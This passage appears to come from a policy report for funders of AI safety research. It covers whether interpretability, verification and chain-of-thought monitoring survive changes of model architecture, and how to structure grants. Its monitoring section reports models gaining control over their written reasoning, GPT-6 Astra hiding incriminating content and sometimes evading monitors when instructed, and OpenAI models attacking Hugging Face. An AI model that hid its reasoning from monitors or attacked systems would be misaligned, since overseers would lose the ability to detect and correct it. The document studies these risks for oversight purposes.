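Circuit analysis has also moved to a new architecture before. It began with convolutional image networks, the subject of an influential 2020 study, and by 2022 researchers were describing induction heads in transformers. They kept the same aim and still tested proposed circuits by intervening in them, but developed new theory for attention.

Explanations can also fail while the network stays the same. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks that had learned a type of algebra. One group proposed an explanation of the algorithm in 2023, another called it incomplete in 2024 and offered a different one, and a third found in 2025 that both were incomplete. ROME also faces competition from newer editing methods that cause fewer side effects.

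### Hybrids, experts and diffusion

These experiments tested Mamba as a complete alternative to the transformer. Hybrids are easier to study with existing tools in one way, because their attention layers still have heads. But a tool that examines only those heads can miss what the recurrent layers do.

How serious this is depends on which layers retrieve earlier information. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) describes experiments that switch off parts of hybrid models to test whether retrieval depends only on attention. If it does, a researcher who wants to know how a hybrid finds an account number on page 3 of a document can ignore the recurrent layers, even when they make up three-quarters of the model. If the recurrent layers also contribute, the researcher has to trace the number through a state that holds other information from the document too. *The Key Handoff*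 (2026) also studies retrieval in hybrids, so researchers were still working on this question two years after the first Mamba experiments.

Patching has a different problem in mixture-of-experts models. Barez and colleagues point out that changing an activation in one layer can make routers in later layers choose different experts. The answer may then change because the patched activation carried the fact, or because the patch sent the text through another part of the network. A researcher can hold the routers' choices fixed, but then the model performs a calculation that it might never perform by itself. There are also many possible paths, since a router that picks 8 of 256 experts has about 410 trillion possible selections in a single layer. The patching code is easy to write, so the main difficulty is again the theoretical one of deciding which of these effects should count.

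Dividing a model into experts can also make it easier to understand. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes automatic labels for the experts in selected layers of three models. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8 out of 1; false alarms and misses both lower this score. The labels were most reliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 6% of its experts for each token and had average scores that were often above 0.9. Three models are too few to establish that using a smaller share of experts makes the labels more reliable, but the result is encouraging because developers have been reducing that share to save computation.

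*RouterInterp* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to explain why a router picks a particular expert. These autoencoders assume that concepts lie along directions in the activation vector, which critics dispute for networks in general. But a router usually applies a single matrix to the vector, so information that doesn't lie along such directions cannot affect its choice. The router's architecture therefore justifies the assumption, which researchers have to make without such a justification for other components.

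Diffusion language models required more adaptation. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of them, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and write that the usual method is "not plug-and-play". An ordinary model reads a complete text up to the current word, but a diffusion model sees a text with gaps, so they had to choose whether to train the autoencoder on the gaps or the visible words, and tried both. For steering, which adds a vector during each of 30 passes over the text, they also had to decide whether to add it at every position or only at those the model was still filling in.

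With these choices, the autoencoders found features that a language model could describe and recognise. Steering often worked better than in comparable ordinary models. It was scored on both how strongly the target concept appeared and how fluent the text remained. The better Dream autoencoder scored higher than the one for Qwen-2.5-7B in five of six layers, including the deepest, where the scores were 0.38 and −0.02.

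The comparison is not quite fair, because a diffusion model gets the same push again at every pass. Dream also started from Qwen's parameters, so its internals may resemble an ordinary model's more than those of a diffusion model trained from scratch would. The method worked on LLaDA too, which was trained from scratch, and this makes the overall result more convincing. Most of the work was retraining, and the two new choices took thought but no new mathematical framework. Circuit analysis would probably need more adaptation, since many of its experiments measure the effect on a single next token, and a diffusion model may write several at once.

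### Proofs about neural networks

In formal verification, a typical specification for an image classifier requires that a given photograph keep its label as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and four colleagues introduced in 2017, handled networks whose only nonlinear operation was ReLU. ReLU has two straight pieces, because max(0, x) is zero for negative inputs and x for positive ones. If you know which piece each ReLU is on, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard method called simplex can check it. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of pieces, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex runs simplex first and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to.

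Katz and his colleagues tested their verification method, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. The researchers proved, for instance, that a network would never give a certain kind of advice when another aircraft was far away.

Most large language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Reluplex's central step splits a function into two straight pieces, so it doesn't apply to SiLU, which is curved. Faster computers would not have helped, because handling SiLU requires a different kind of argument.

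Later tools mostly use bounds. For example, if a ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least 0, at least x, and at most ¾(x + 1). A program can carry such linear bounds from layer to layer to compute a guaranteed range for the network's output. If the range is too wide to prove the specification, the program divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The same approach works for SiLU or any other operation once somebody has derived suitable bounds and proved them correct.

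Verification methods have become much easier to extend to new architectures. CROWN provided bounds for general activation functions in 2018, and its successor, α,β-CROWN, has repeatedly won the field's annual competition since 2021. α,β-CROWN accepts many kinds of layer, so a new architecture requires new proofs only for operations the method doesn't already cover. In 2020, another group extended similar bounds to small transformers with up to three layers.

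Attention is still difficult to verify because it multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the input, whereas a simple ReLU network multiplies its input only by fixed parameters. Modern state-space models also multiply quantities that depend on the input, and they do so at every token, so small errors in the bounds can build up. If each token makes the guaranteed range 5% wider than necessary, the range is about 130 times too wide after 100 tokens, and the proof is almost useless.

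Current tools can verify properties of some convolutional networks with millions of parameters. The annual competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but some of the specifications let only a single pixel change. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16. Parameter count is at best a rough guide to difficulty, since a narrow claim about a large network can be easier to prove than a broad claim about a small one. But nobody can yet prove a useful safety property of a whole frontier model, whatever its architecture.

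Another obstacle, besides size, is stating mathematically what is to be proved. A programmer can do this for "the label stays the same" but has no comparable formula for "the model does not deceive its user". ARIA avoids this problem by verifying what AI systems produce, where the specification can describe a program or a power grid. A government that funded proofs about language models themselves would therefore face more immediate problems than the replacement of the transformer.

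### What it costs to keep up

Retraining is expensive, but changes of architecture cause only part of the expense. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and help researchers trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters. At $3 an hour, 5,000 GPU-hours would cost $15,000. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same work on Kimi K3 would cost about $4.7 million. Barez and colleagues consider this kind of analysis currently intractable for frontier models.

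A laboratory has to bear much of this cost for every new model it studies, even if the architecture never changes. Even further training of the same model can make a tool less accurate. Wang, Jiang and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream to a version that had been further trained to follow instructions. The autoencoders worked almost as well as newly trained ones in five of the six layers tested, but clearly worse in the deepest.

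Adapting a method to a new architecture could cost much less than starting again if the theory behind it still holds. In a hypothetical example, a team spends £3 million on an interpretability method: £2 million on developing and checking the theory, £500,000 on code and £500,000 on training its tools. If a new architecture requires only new code and retraining, the team needs another £1 million, a third of the original cost. If the team would have retrained its tools for the next transformer anyway, only the £500,000 for code is extra. The cost approaches £3 million only if the theory fails as well, as partly happened when researchers tried to cut single connections in Mamba.

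The assumption is therefore wrong for probes and steering, at least in the models that researchers have tried. It is mostly wrong for sparse autoencoders, and closer to true for circuit methods that refer to particular components. The evidence comes mainly from models with at most eight billion parameters, and from researchers who chose methods they could reasonably hope to transfer. Researchers who failed to adapt a method may not have published the attempt.

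Demand for interpretability tools could also fall even if the tools still work on new architectures. Companies and researchers now use AI agents to investigate other models, and these agents can use probes and similar tools or ask the other model many questions. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which current tools for reading activations gave such agents no clear advantage. If that remains true, companies will have little reason to pay for retraining the tools every few months.

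## Whether monitoring written reasoning survives a change of design

Researchers have to retrain a sparse autoencoder for every new model, but they can often use the same chain-of-thought monitor on many models. The monitor, usually a language model, reads what another model writes before that model answers or acts, and flags anything suspicious. It works the same way whether attention or recurrent layers produced the text, but the text has to contain the reasoning that leads to the action.

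Investigators already rely on models' written reasoning. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A policy expert said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Some researchers also want to use monitoring in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that such safety cases require the most advanced AI systems to "keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought". If those systems stop producing reasoning that can be monitored, the research will no longer apply to them.

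### Why the reasoning passes through text

Information in a transformer moves only from the first layer to the last. The last layer's output can return to the first only as a token, which the model writes and then reads on its next pass. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a problem, and the problem takes 500 steps that must happen in order. The model needs nine passes, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least eight times.

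*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the externalized reasoning property: for hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. Only the need to write comes from the architecture. The writing is readable because models learn from human text during training and tend to use words as people do, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving words private meanings.

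Models also write out reasoning that they could do internally. This makes them easier to monitor, but further training can change the tendency.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the argument about layers into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can carry out between points that people can read. Each step in the chain is a simple operation on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals.

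For Gemma 3 27B, an open transformer from Google, they calculate a depth of at most 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens. This bound is 11,662 at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20. Depth grows very differently in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of entries in an activation vector, and C is the number of reasoning steps.

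| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in C unreadable vectors | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If Gemma 3 27B reasoned in a thousand unreadable vectors, its depth could reach about 11.7 million.

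The formula for recurrent networks is a general upper limit, and it overstates the depth of hybrids such as Kimi K3. Kimi's update is linear in the state, so a circuit can combine the effects of many tokens in pairs, much as it would add a list of numbers, and the depth of such a layer grows with log T rather than T. The switch to linear recurrent layers has therefore probably done little to make written reasoning unnecessary.

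Opaque serial depth measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, not how well it uses that room. Deciding which points count as readable also takes judgement, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a more practical version that measures the depth between points rooted in natural language.

### Designs that need less text

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, late 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector from a model's last layer straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence usually commits to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of searching. Later researchers have mostly studied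 such methods on small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for instance, used models ranging from GPT-2 to one with four billion parameters.

Another approach sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. If the 60-layer model in the example ran all its layers ten times, it could finish the 500-step problem without writing anything down. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more loops, up to 50, but they called it a proof of concept. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop requires more computation, because it adds another pass through the shared layers, and that standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for every loop. Fifty loops therefore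 take 50 times the memory in that part of the model.

Looped models have improved since then, though unevenly. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) still describes the gains from extra loops as unreliable. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report that their method, LOTUS, is the first of its kind to match written reasoning in a model with three billion parameters. It finishes the reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times as fast as written reasoning does.

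LOTUS's hidden steps are also fairly readable. When Fan and colleagues converted its internal vectors into words, they recovered the expected steps and sometimes valid alternatives. They had trained each vector to match a step in a written solution, which probably explains much of the readability. A developer who rewarded only correct answers would have less reason to expect readable steps.

DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google, provides a more detailed test. It passes a set of vectors along with the text from each step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque serial depth was 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary model if nobody could read what passed between steps, but only 1.1 times if people could.

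To find out which figure was closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues limited the information in the vectors. The model did as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science when each vector could carry only the eight most likely tokens for its position, or only those with a probability above 3%. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at nearby words in the final text. The researchers then adapted existing monitoring tests and found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model.

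So the method can survive a large change in how a model generates text. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on details of DiffusionGemma, including a step that pulls its vectors towards those for real words, and that heavy reinforcement learning might undo it. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes the model, but anyone with the model's parameters could repeat most of these experiments.

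### The warning in 2025

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025. Its 41 authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They called monitoring an imperfect but unusual opportunity that developers could easily lose, and listed four ways to lose it:

- Developers might scale up reinforcement learning that rewards only results, until the reasoning drifts away from normal language.
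- They might train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or to avoid offensive content, which could make it a less faithful record.
- They might put indirect pressure on it, since the parameters that write the reasoning also write the answers that people rate.
- They might adopt an architecture that doesn't need written reasoning.

Only the last of these involves architecture.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They suggested that a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version, and that one that chose a less readable architecture should explain why. They did not ask for a ban, and they warned that a firm promise to protect written reasoning in its present form might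 rule out better safety methods.

OpenAI has tested extensively whether models' written reasoning can be monitored. In April 2026 it released most of the datasets from these tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). By November it was testing monitorability during training as well as before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). Its tests have also produced the clearest evidence that the opportunity to monitor written reasoning is shrinking.

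### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. But monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard tests, according to a passage from the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, an article on the forum LessWrong.

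Scores rose quickly on one test of whether models can control their written reasoning. The test gives a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as not to use a certain word, and checks whether it obeys. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra on reasoning of about a thousand tokens. In March, OpenAI had reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 on longer reasoning, which is harder to control, and had called such low scores a good sign, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A government that approved a three-year project because of the March result would have had to reconsider within six months.

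Astra also has a new architecture. Kahn reports that part of the network uses looped layers, which critics blamed for the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's calculation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has published neither design. If it is true, the increase is modest, since the largest Gemma 3 model has 2.6 times the opaque serial depth of the smallest and people generally regard the two as the same kind of system.

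Yet Astra is much better than its rivals at solving problems without written reasoning. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of success were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved half the problems, Astra would solve about 90%. Doubling the depth may not be enough to explain this gap.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring, none of which involves looped layers. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

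OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists Pachocki among its senior authors, gives architecture a somewhat larger role. It finds that better pretraining and some changes of architecture both improve reasoning without text. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In March, researchers had found that one common kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced that control. The two results may concern different training methods, but they suggest that nobody can yet confidently predict the effect of a new training run. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

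This matters to a funder because a ban on looped layers would leave most of these causes in place. Suppose 90% of harmful plans appear in the written reasoning and a monitor catches 90% of those, or 81% of the total. If only half the plans appear in the next model's written reasoning, whether because of architecture or training, the same monitor catches 45%, and even a perfect one could catch no more than half.

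### Can funders keep reasoning readable?

Developers choose a model's architecture and training, so a funder might try to influence those choices instead of just waiting for the next model. Many people in the industry want some kind of rule. Kahn quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety requirements for continued development.

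A research grant gives a government little leverage over model design, because it binds the university that receives the money, not the company that builds the model. Buying models gives it more leverage. A ministry that spends £20 million a year on AI models might pay 30% extra, or £6 million, for readable reasoning. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, so no company would train a separate one for that ministry. Fifty such buyers acting together could offer £300 million a year, which might influence the design of a model the company already planned to train. Unlike the US Navy with nuclear reactors, governments are late and fairly small customers for language models.

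Commercial pressure works against readable reasoning. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. In some cases, a buyer could therefore get more readable reasoning by accepting a slower and more expensive service.

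No public body is known to have made readable reasoning a condition of a grant or purchase. One may have done so without attracting notice, since governments leave many contracts and grant agreements unpublished. Recent bills in the United States don't seem to require it either:

- The Illinois Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors, according to NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).
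- Anthropic's draft federal bill would require safety tests, regular outside reviews and incident reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government approval before release, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

None of these accounts mentions readable reasoning, although an auditor or approving agency could choose to ask about it.

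Voluntary commitments are also in doubt. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-written the 2025 position paper before joining the company. Balesni wrote that they had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring, and Korbak believes he lost his job for raising such concerns. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns.

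A contract that requires reasoning to look clear and harmless could make monitoring less reliable. The easiest way for a company to comply is to train the reasoning to look that way, and the text may then reveal less about what the model will do. It would be safer for the contract to require outside tests of how well a monitor can detect known misbehaviour, and to forbid the company from training on those tests.

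*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, suggests that companies also report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and that an outside organisation verify the figures. A company could give the depth as a multiple of a public model's, so it would not have to publish its design. Redwood Research also wants companies to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

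### What to ask before paying

A funder should first find out whether a project relies on models that need to write out their reasoning to complete a task or on models that merely tend to do so. The applicants can test this by giving a model the same tasks with and without a chain of thought. If it does equally well without one, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety. The tasks should resemble the harm the project is concerned with, because a model may need to write when it plans a long intrusion but not when it makes a single bad decision.

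Applicants should know how they would find out about a change of design. A team that studies open models can measure a model's opaque serial depth with a free calculator from Google DeepMind. A team that studies closed models depends on what the company discloses, and may have to infer a change from falling scores. Redwood Research suggests that outside experts review the evidence about every six months. The same interval makes sense for a project, given how quickly the scores changed in 2026.

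Public funding may add little to some of this work, because OpenAI already tests its own models and has strong reasons to build better monitors for them. A public team adds more if it compares models from several companies, checks the companies' claims or studies designs that have not yet reached the market.

Finally, the funder should ask which parts of the project would still be useful if the next models wrote out very little of their reasoning. A monitor that reads only written reasoning would be almost useless, but a collection of realistic tasks with known misbehaviour would still help researchers test monitors that look at a model's actions or activations. Engels and colleagues reused monitoring tests in this way when they moved from an ordinary model to a diffusion model. If a proposal contains nothing of that kind, the funder should judge it as a tool for current models and ask whether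 it will be ready within months.

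## How funders can limit the risk

Funders can ask applicants, at almost no cost, which parts of their work would still be useful if the model architecture changed. Acting on the answers costs more, because money spent on a second approach, or on tests with another kind of model, is no longer available for the original research. Funders therefore have to weigh the cost of each precaution against the loss it is likely to prevent.

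### Several approaches at once

In a 1961 article, the economist Richard Nelson argued that funding two teams to work on the same problem can be cheaper than funding one, because nobody knows at the start which design is good and early work costs little compared with full development. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out Nelson's example.

An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and test flights then show how good the design is. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of being good. The air force finishes a good design if it has one, and otherwise finishes a poor one.

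| Prototypes built at the same time | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million and lowers the expected cost of finishing the aircraft by $12 million. A third adds $2.8 million to the total but saves more than four months, so it is worth building if a month is worth $1 million, as Nelson assumed. A fourth is not worth building at that value.

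Scherer objects that the example leaves out a slower option. The air force could build one prototype and start another only if the first turned out to be poor. Building up to three prototypes in turn has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than in any row of the table, but an expected time of 65.7 months. Compared with building three at once, this saves about $10 million and takes 19 months longer, so it is better only if a month of delay costs less than about $540,000. Delay is a serious drawback when a safety technique depends on a model design that may go out of use. If a fifth of designs go out of use each year, a 19-month delay removes about 30% of a technique's expected years of use.

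*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) makes an earlier version of the argument and gives the clearest account of when to favour parallel projects. They are most useful when the advance sought is large, experts are unsure which approach is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the finished system. Much AI safety research meets the first two conditions. It meets the third when a small open model is enough for the early experiments, but not when the team has to train a large model from scratch.

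The fighter example also assumes that each prototype succeeds or fails independently. Safety projects that study the same architecture share the risk that it falls out of use. Suppose each of three projects has a 40% chance of producing a working technique, and each architecture has a 50% chance of staying in use long enough for the technique to matter. The chance that at least one project produces a working technique is 78%. If all three study one architecture, the chance of getting at least one useful technique is half that, or 39%. If they study three architectures that fall out of use independently of each other, it is 49%. If their techniques would work on any architecture, it is the full 78%. In this example, spreading the money over several architectures helps, but much less than choosing methods that transfer.

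Splitting the money has a drawback too, because it may leave a team too small to do anything difficult. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a submission to the US government from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, criticizes the standard grant in American biomedical research, which pays about $600,000 over three to five years. It argues that no such grant could have supported AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and recommends block grants of $10–50 million a year to independent research institutions. IFP makes this case for AI in scientific discovery, but a safety team that trains large models needs much the same mix of engineers and computers.

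Whether it makes sense to split a budget among several small teams depends on whether the research has a minimum cost. Suppose a funder has £12 million and one large team would have a 50% chance of success. Three teams with £4 million each are more likely to produce at least one success if each has more than a 21% chance, assuming their chances are independent. But if the experiment needs £10 million of computing, none of the three can run it.

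### Releasing the money in steps

A funder that can afford only one approach can still use staged funding, in which each new payment depends on a review that can stop the programme.

A hypothetical programme costs £60 million. It has an even chance of returning £100 million, if its design stays relevant, or £10 million, if the design goes out of use. The funder can commit everything at the start, or spend £15 million and then decide whether to continue based on what has happened. If it stops then, it keeps £5 million of lasting value, such as datasets and trained people.

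| | Design stays relevant | Design goes out of use | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit £60 million at once | +£40 million | −£50 million | −£5 million |
| Spend £15 million, then decide | +£40 million | −£10 million | +£15 million |

The whole improvement comes from the bad case, where the loss falls from £50 million to £10 million.

Staging can also reduce what a successful programme achieves. A good engineer may turn down a job that could end in a year, and a team that fears the next review may choose experiments that will produce a neat result in time for it. Every £2 million this takes off the £100 million value of a success lowers the staged programme's expected value by £1 million. If a success is worth £70 million, the expected value is zero. Between £60 million and £70 million, staging is still better than full commitment, but the funder would do better to keep its money.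 At £60 million, staging has the same expected value as full commitment, −£5 million, and below that it is worse.

The funder may be able to protect that £100 million cheaply by guaranteeing staff their salaries while they look for other work if it stops the programme. If the salaries would total £3 million and the chance of stopping is 50%, the expected cost is £1.5 million. The guarantee is worth making if, without it, the value of success would fall by more than £3 million.

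The example assumes that reviewers have perfect knowledge, which real reviewers don't. If they can identify only half of the designs that will become obsolete, the staged programme is worth £5 million instead of £15 million. If they also wrongly stop one in five programmes whose designs would have lasted, it is worth nothing, which is still better than the −£5 million without a review.

Timing makes this problem worse. At the rough rate at which leading architectures have changed since 2012, about 8% a year, a third of designs would lose their lead during a five-year programme, but fewer than a quarter of those losses would come in the first year. A single review after twelve months would therefore be too early for most of them, unless the reviewers could see the change coming. Several smaller reviews would catch more, at the price of more paperwork and more anxiety. (LawZero's funding announcement,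 as far as it goes, mentions no reviews at all.)

### What a call can ask for

Reviews matter less if the programme can switch to another model architecture without a new competition. This is easier when the call for proposals names a problem rather than an architecture. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for the Alignment Project grant scheme, addresses how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Neither problem is tied to a particular architecture. The institute lists more specific topics for each academic discipline, but also invites proposals that fit none of them.

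Such a call lets applicants, rather than the funder, choose the design, and they may choose narrowly. The first awards include a project by economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere on rules and incentives for AI systems, most of which would apply to any network. Another award went to a Stanford project on a new optimizer, which will also test a change to the attention blocks of transformers. A change of architecture could make that part of the Stanford work obsolete and leave the economists' work almost unaffected. This variety makes selection harder, because reviewers have to compare a theorem about incentives with an experiment on training.

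A government can go further and pay only for results. IFP recommends funding interpretability through prizes and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy any product that meets stated criteria. Researchers disagree about which interpretability methods will work, and IFP argues that prizes would avoid tying the research to one method or organisation.

Prizes shift that risk from funders to researchers. A team that must spend £2 million for a one-in-five chance of winning needs a prize of more than £10 million to justify the attempt, and few university laboratories could raise the £2 million. The prize criteria can also tie research to one technical approach. One of IFP's suggested categories is circuit discovery, which assumes a particular way of explaining a network. A prize for predicting when a model will deceive its user would let researchers choose their own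 approach, if someone could write a fair test for it.

### Tests on more than one kind of model

A funder that wants methods to transfer between models could require every team to test its method on at least two model families. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* does not include this requirement. Its five criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's likelihood of delivering.

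The duty could be expensive. In the earlier example, an interpretability method cost £3 million, and new code and retraining for another architecture cost £1 million more. A fund of £12 million could pay for four such projects without the duty and three with it. Suppose there is an even chance that the leading architecture changes while people still need the techniques, and that 40% of techniques would carry over without planning. If every project succeeds, four projects produce 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 2.8 usable techniques on average. Three projects match that only if about 87% of their techniques carry over.

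Requiring each team only to repeat its main result on a second family looks more reasonable. If this cost £300,000 per team, the fund could pay for about 3.6 projects' worth of work, and it would break even if 54% of the techniques carried over. Finding out that a method does not transfer is also useful, because the next user won't have to discover this during an emergency.

A rule that requires testing a method on two models would need careful wording. Otherwise, two transformers from different companies would satisfy it and show very little about whether the method works on other architectures. The two models should differ in whatever the method relies on. For a method that reads attention heads, that could mean one model with full attention and one hybrid. For a chain-of-thought monitor, it could mean one model that has to write out its reasoning and one that can do more of it internally.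 Studies of economic incentives or data-centre locks should be exempt.

Tests like these are easier to arrange if the team can choose its computers and models during the project. Suppose a funder can buy machines for £4 million or rent equivalent ones for £1.5 million a year. Over four years, renting costs £2 million more. If the project ends after one year and the used machines would sell for £2 million, renting saves £500,000. Renting therefore limits the loss if the project ends early, but a funder that is confident of using the machines for the full four years should buy them.

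Computing credits can also restrict a team. The Alignment Project offers credits for cloud computing and API credits, the latter of which pay for access to a company's models over the internet. API access is enough for behavioural tests, but an interpretability team would need cloud machines and a model with published parameters.

### Published stopping rules

ARIA dropped its machine-learning strand because its programme director was willing to recommend it and the agency's leaders agreed. Another programme might not have such a director. A stopping rule written before the work starts makes the decision less dependent on one person's candour.

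The rule for stopping funding should match how the work is likely to become obsolete. A tool that finds security flaws is most at risk of being overtaken, so its funder could stop if a commercial model finds 90% of the flaws the tool was meant to find. A monitor for written reasoning is more at risk of having nothing to monitor, so its funder could stop if the latest models do equally well on the test tasks without writing anything down. MITI could similarly have made funding for the final Fifth Generation machines depend on a forecast of what commercial workstations could do by the time those machines were ready.

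If funders publish the rule, applicants know the risk before they accept a job, and supporters find it harder to argue later that nobody could have expected the programme to end. But officials who write the rule in 2026 are guessing what will matter in 2029. Teams may concentrate on the measured score, and a minister who likes the programme may ignore the result. A bad score should probably trigger a review by outsiders, who can continue the programme if they explain why in public.

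Kraprayoon recommends a milder measure for the United States, an annual survey of progress in which the government identifies the most pressing safety and security problems. Officials could use it to direct new funding, though it would not require them to end any existing funding.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the scheme awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The average grant was about £450,000 (roughly US$600,000), close to the size that IFP considers too small for the most ambitious work.

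The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries and a shortlist of 101. The call opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, and the institute planned to decide by 19 November, which is quick for a public scheme. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert the institute assigned to them.

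The institute pays most grants monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. This form of staged funding limits how much money a stalled project can receive, but a small organisation has to pay salaries before the grant arrives, and the guidance allows advance payment only in exceptional circumstances.

Canada contributed C$1 million through CIFAR, according to the Government of Canada. It has since promised LawZero about 150 times as much. LawZero is also one of the Alignment Project's 60 grantees, for work on Scientist AI. The project's grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, so LawZero's grant could have served as a cheap first stage for the larger commitment. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that the two governments waited for its results.

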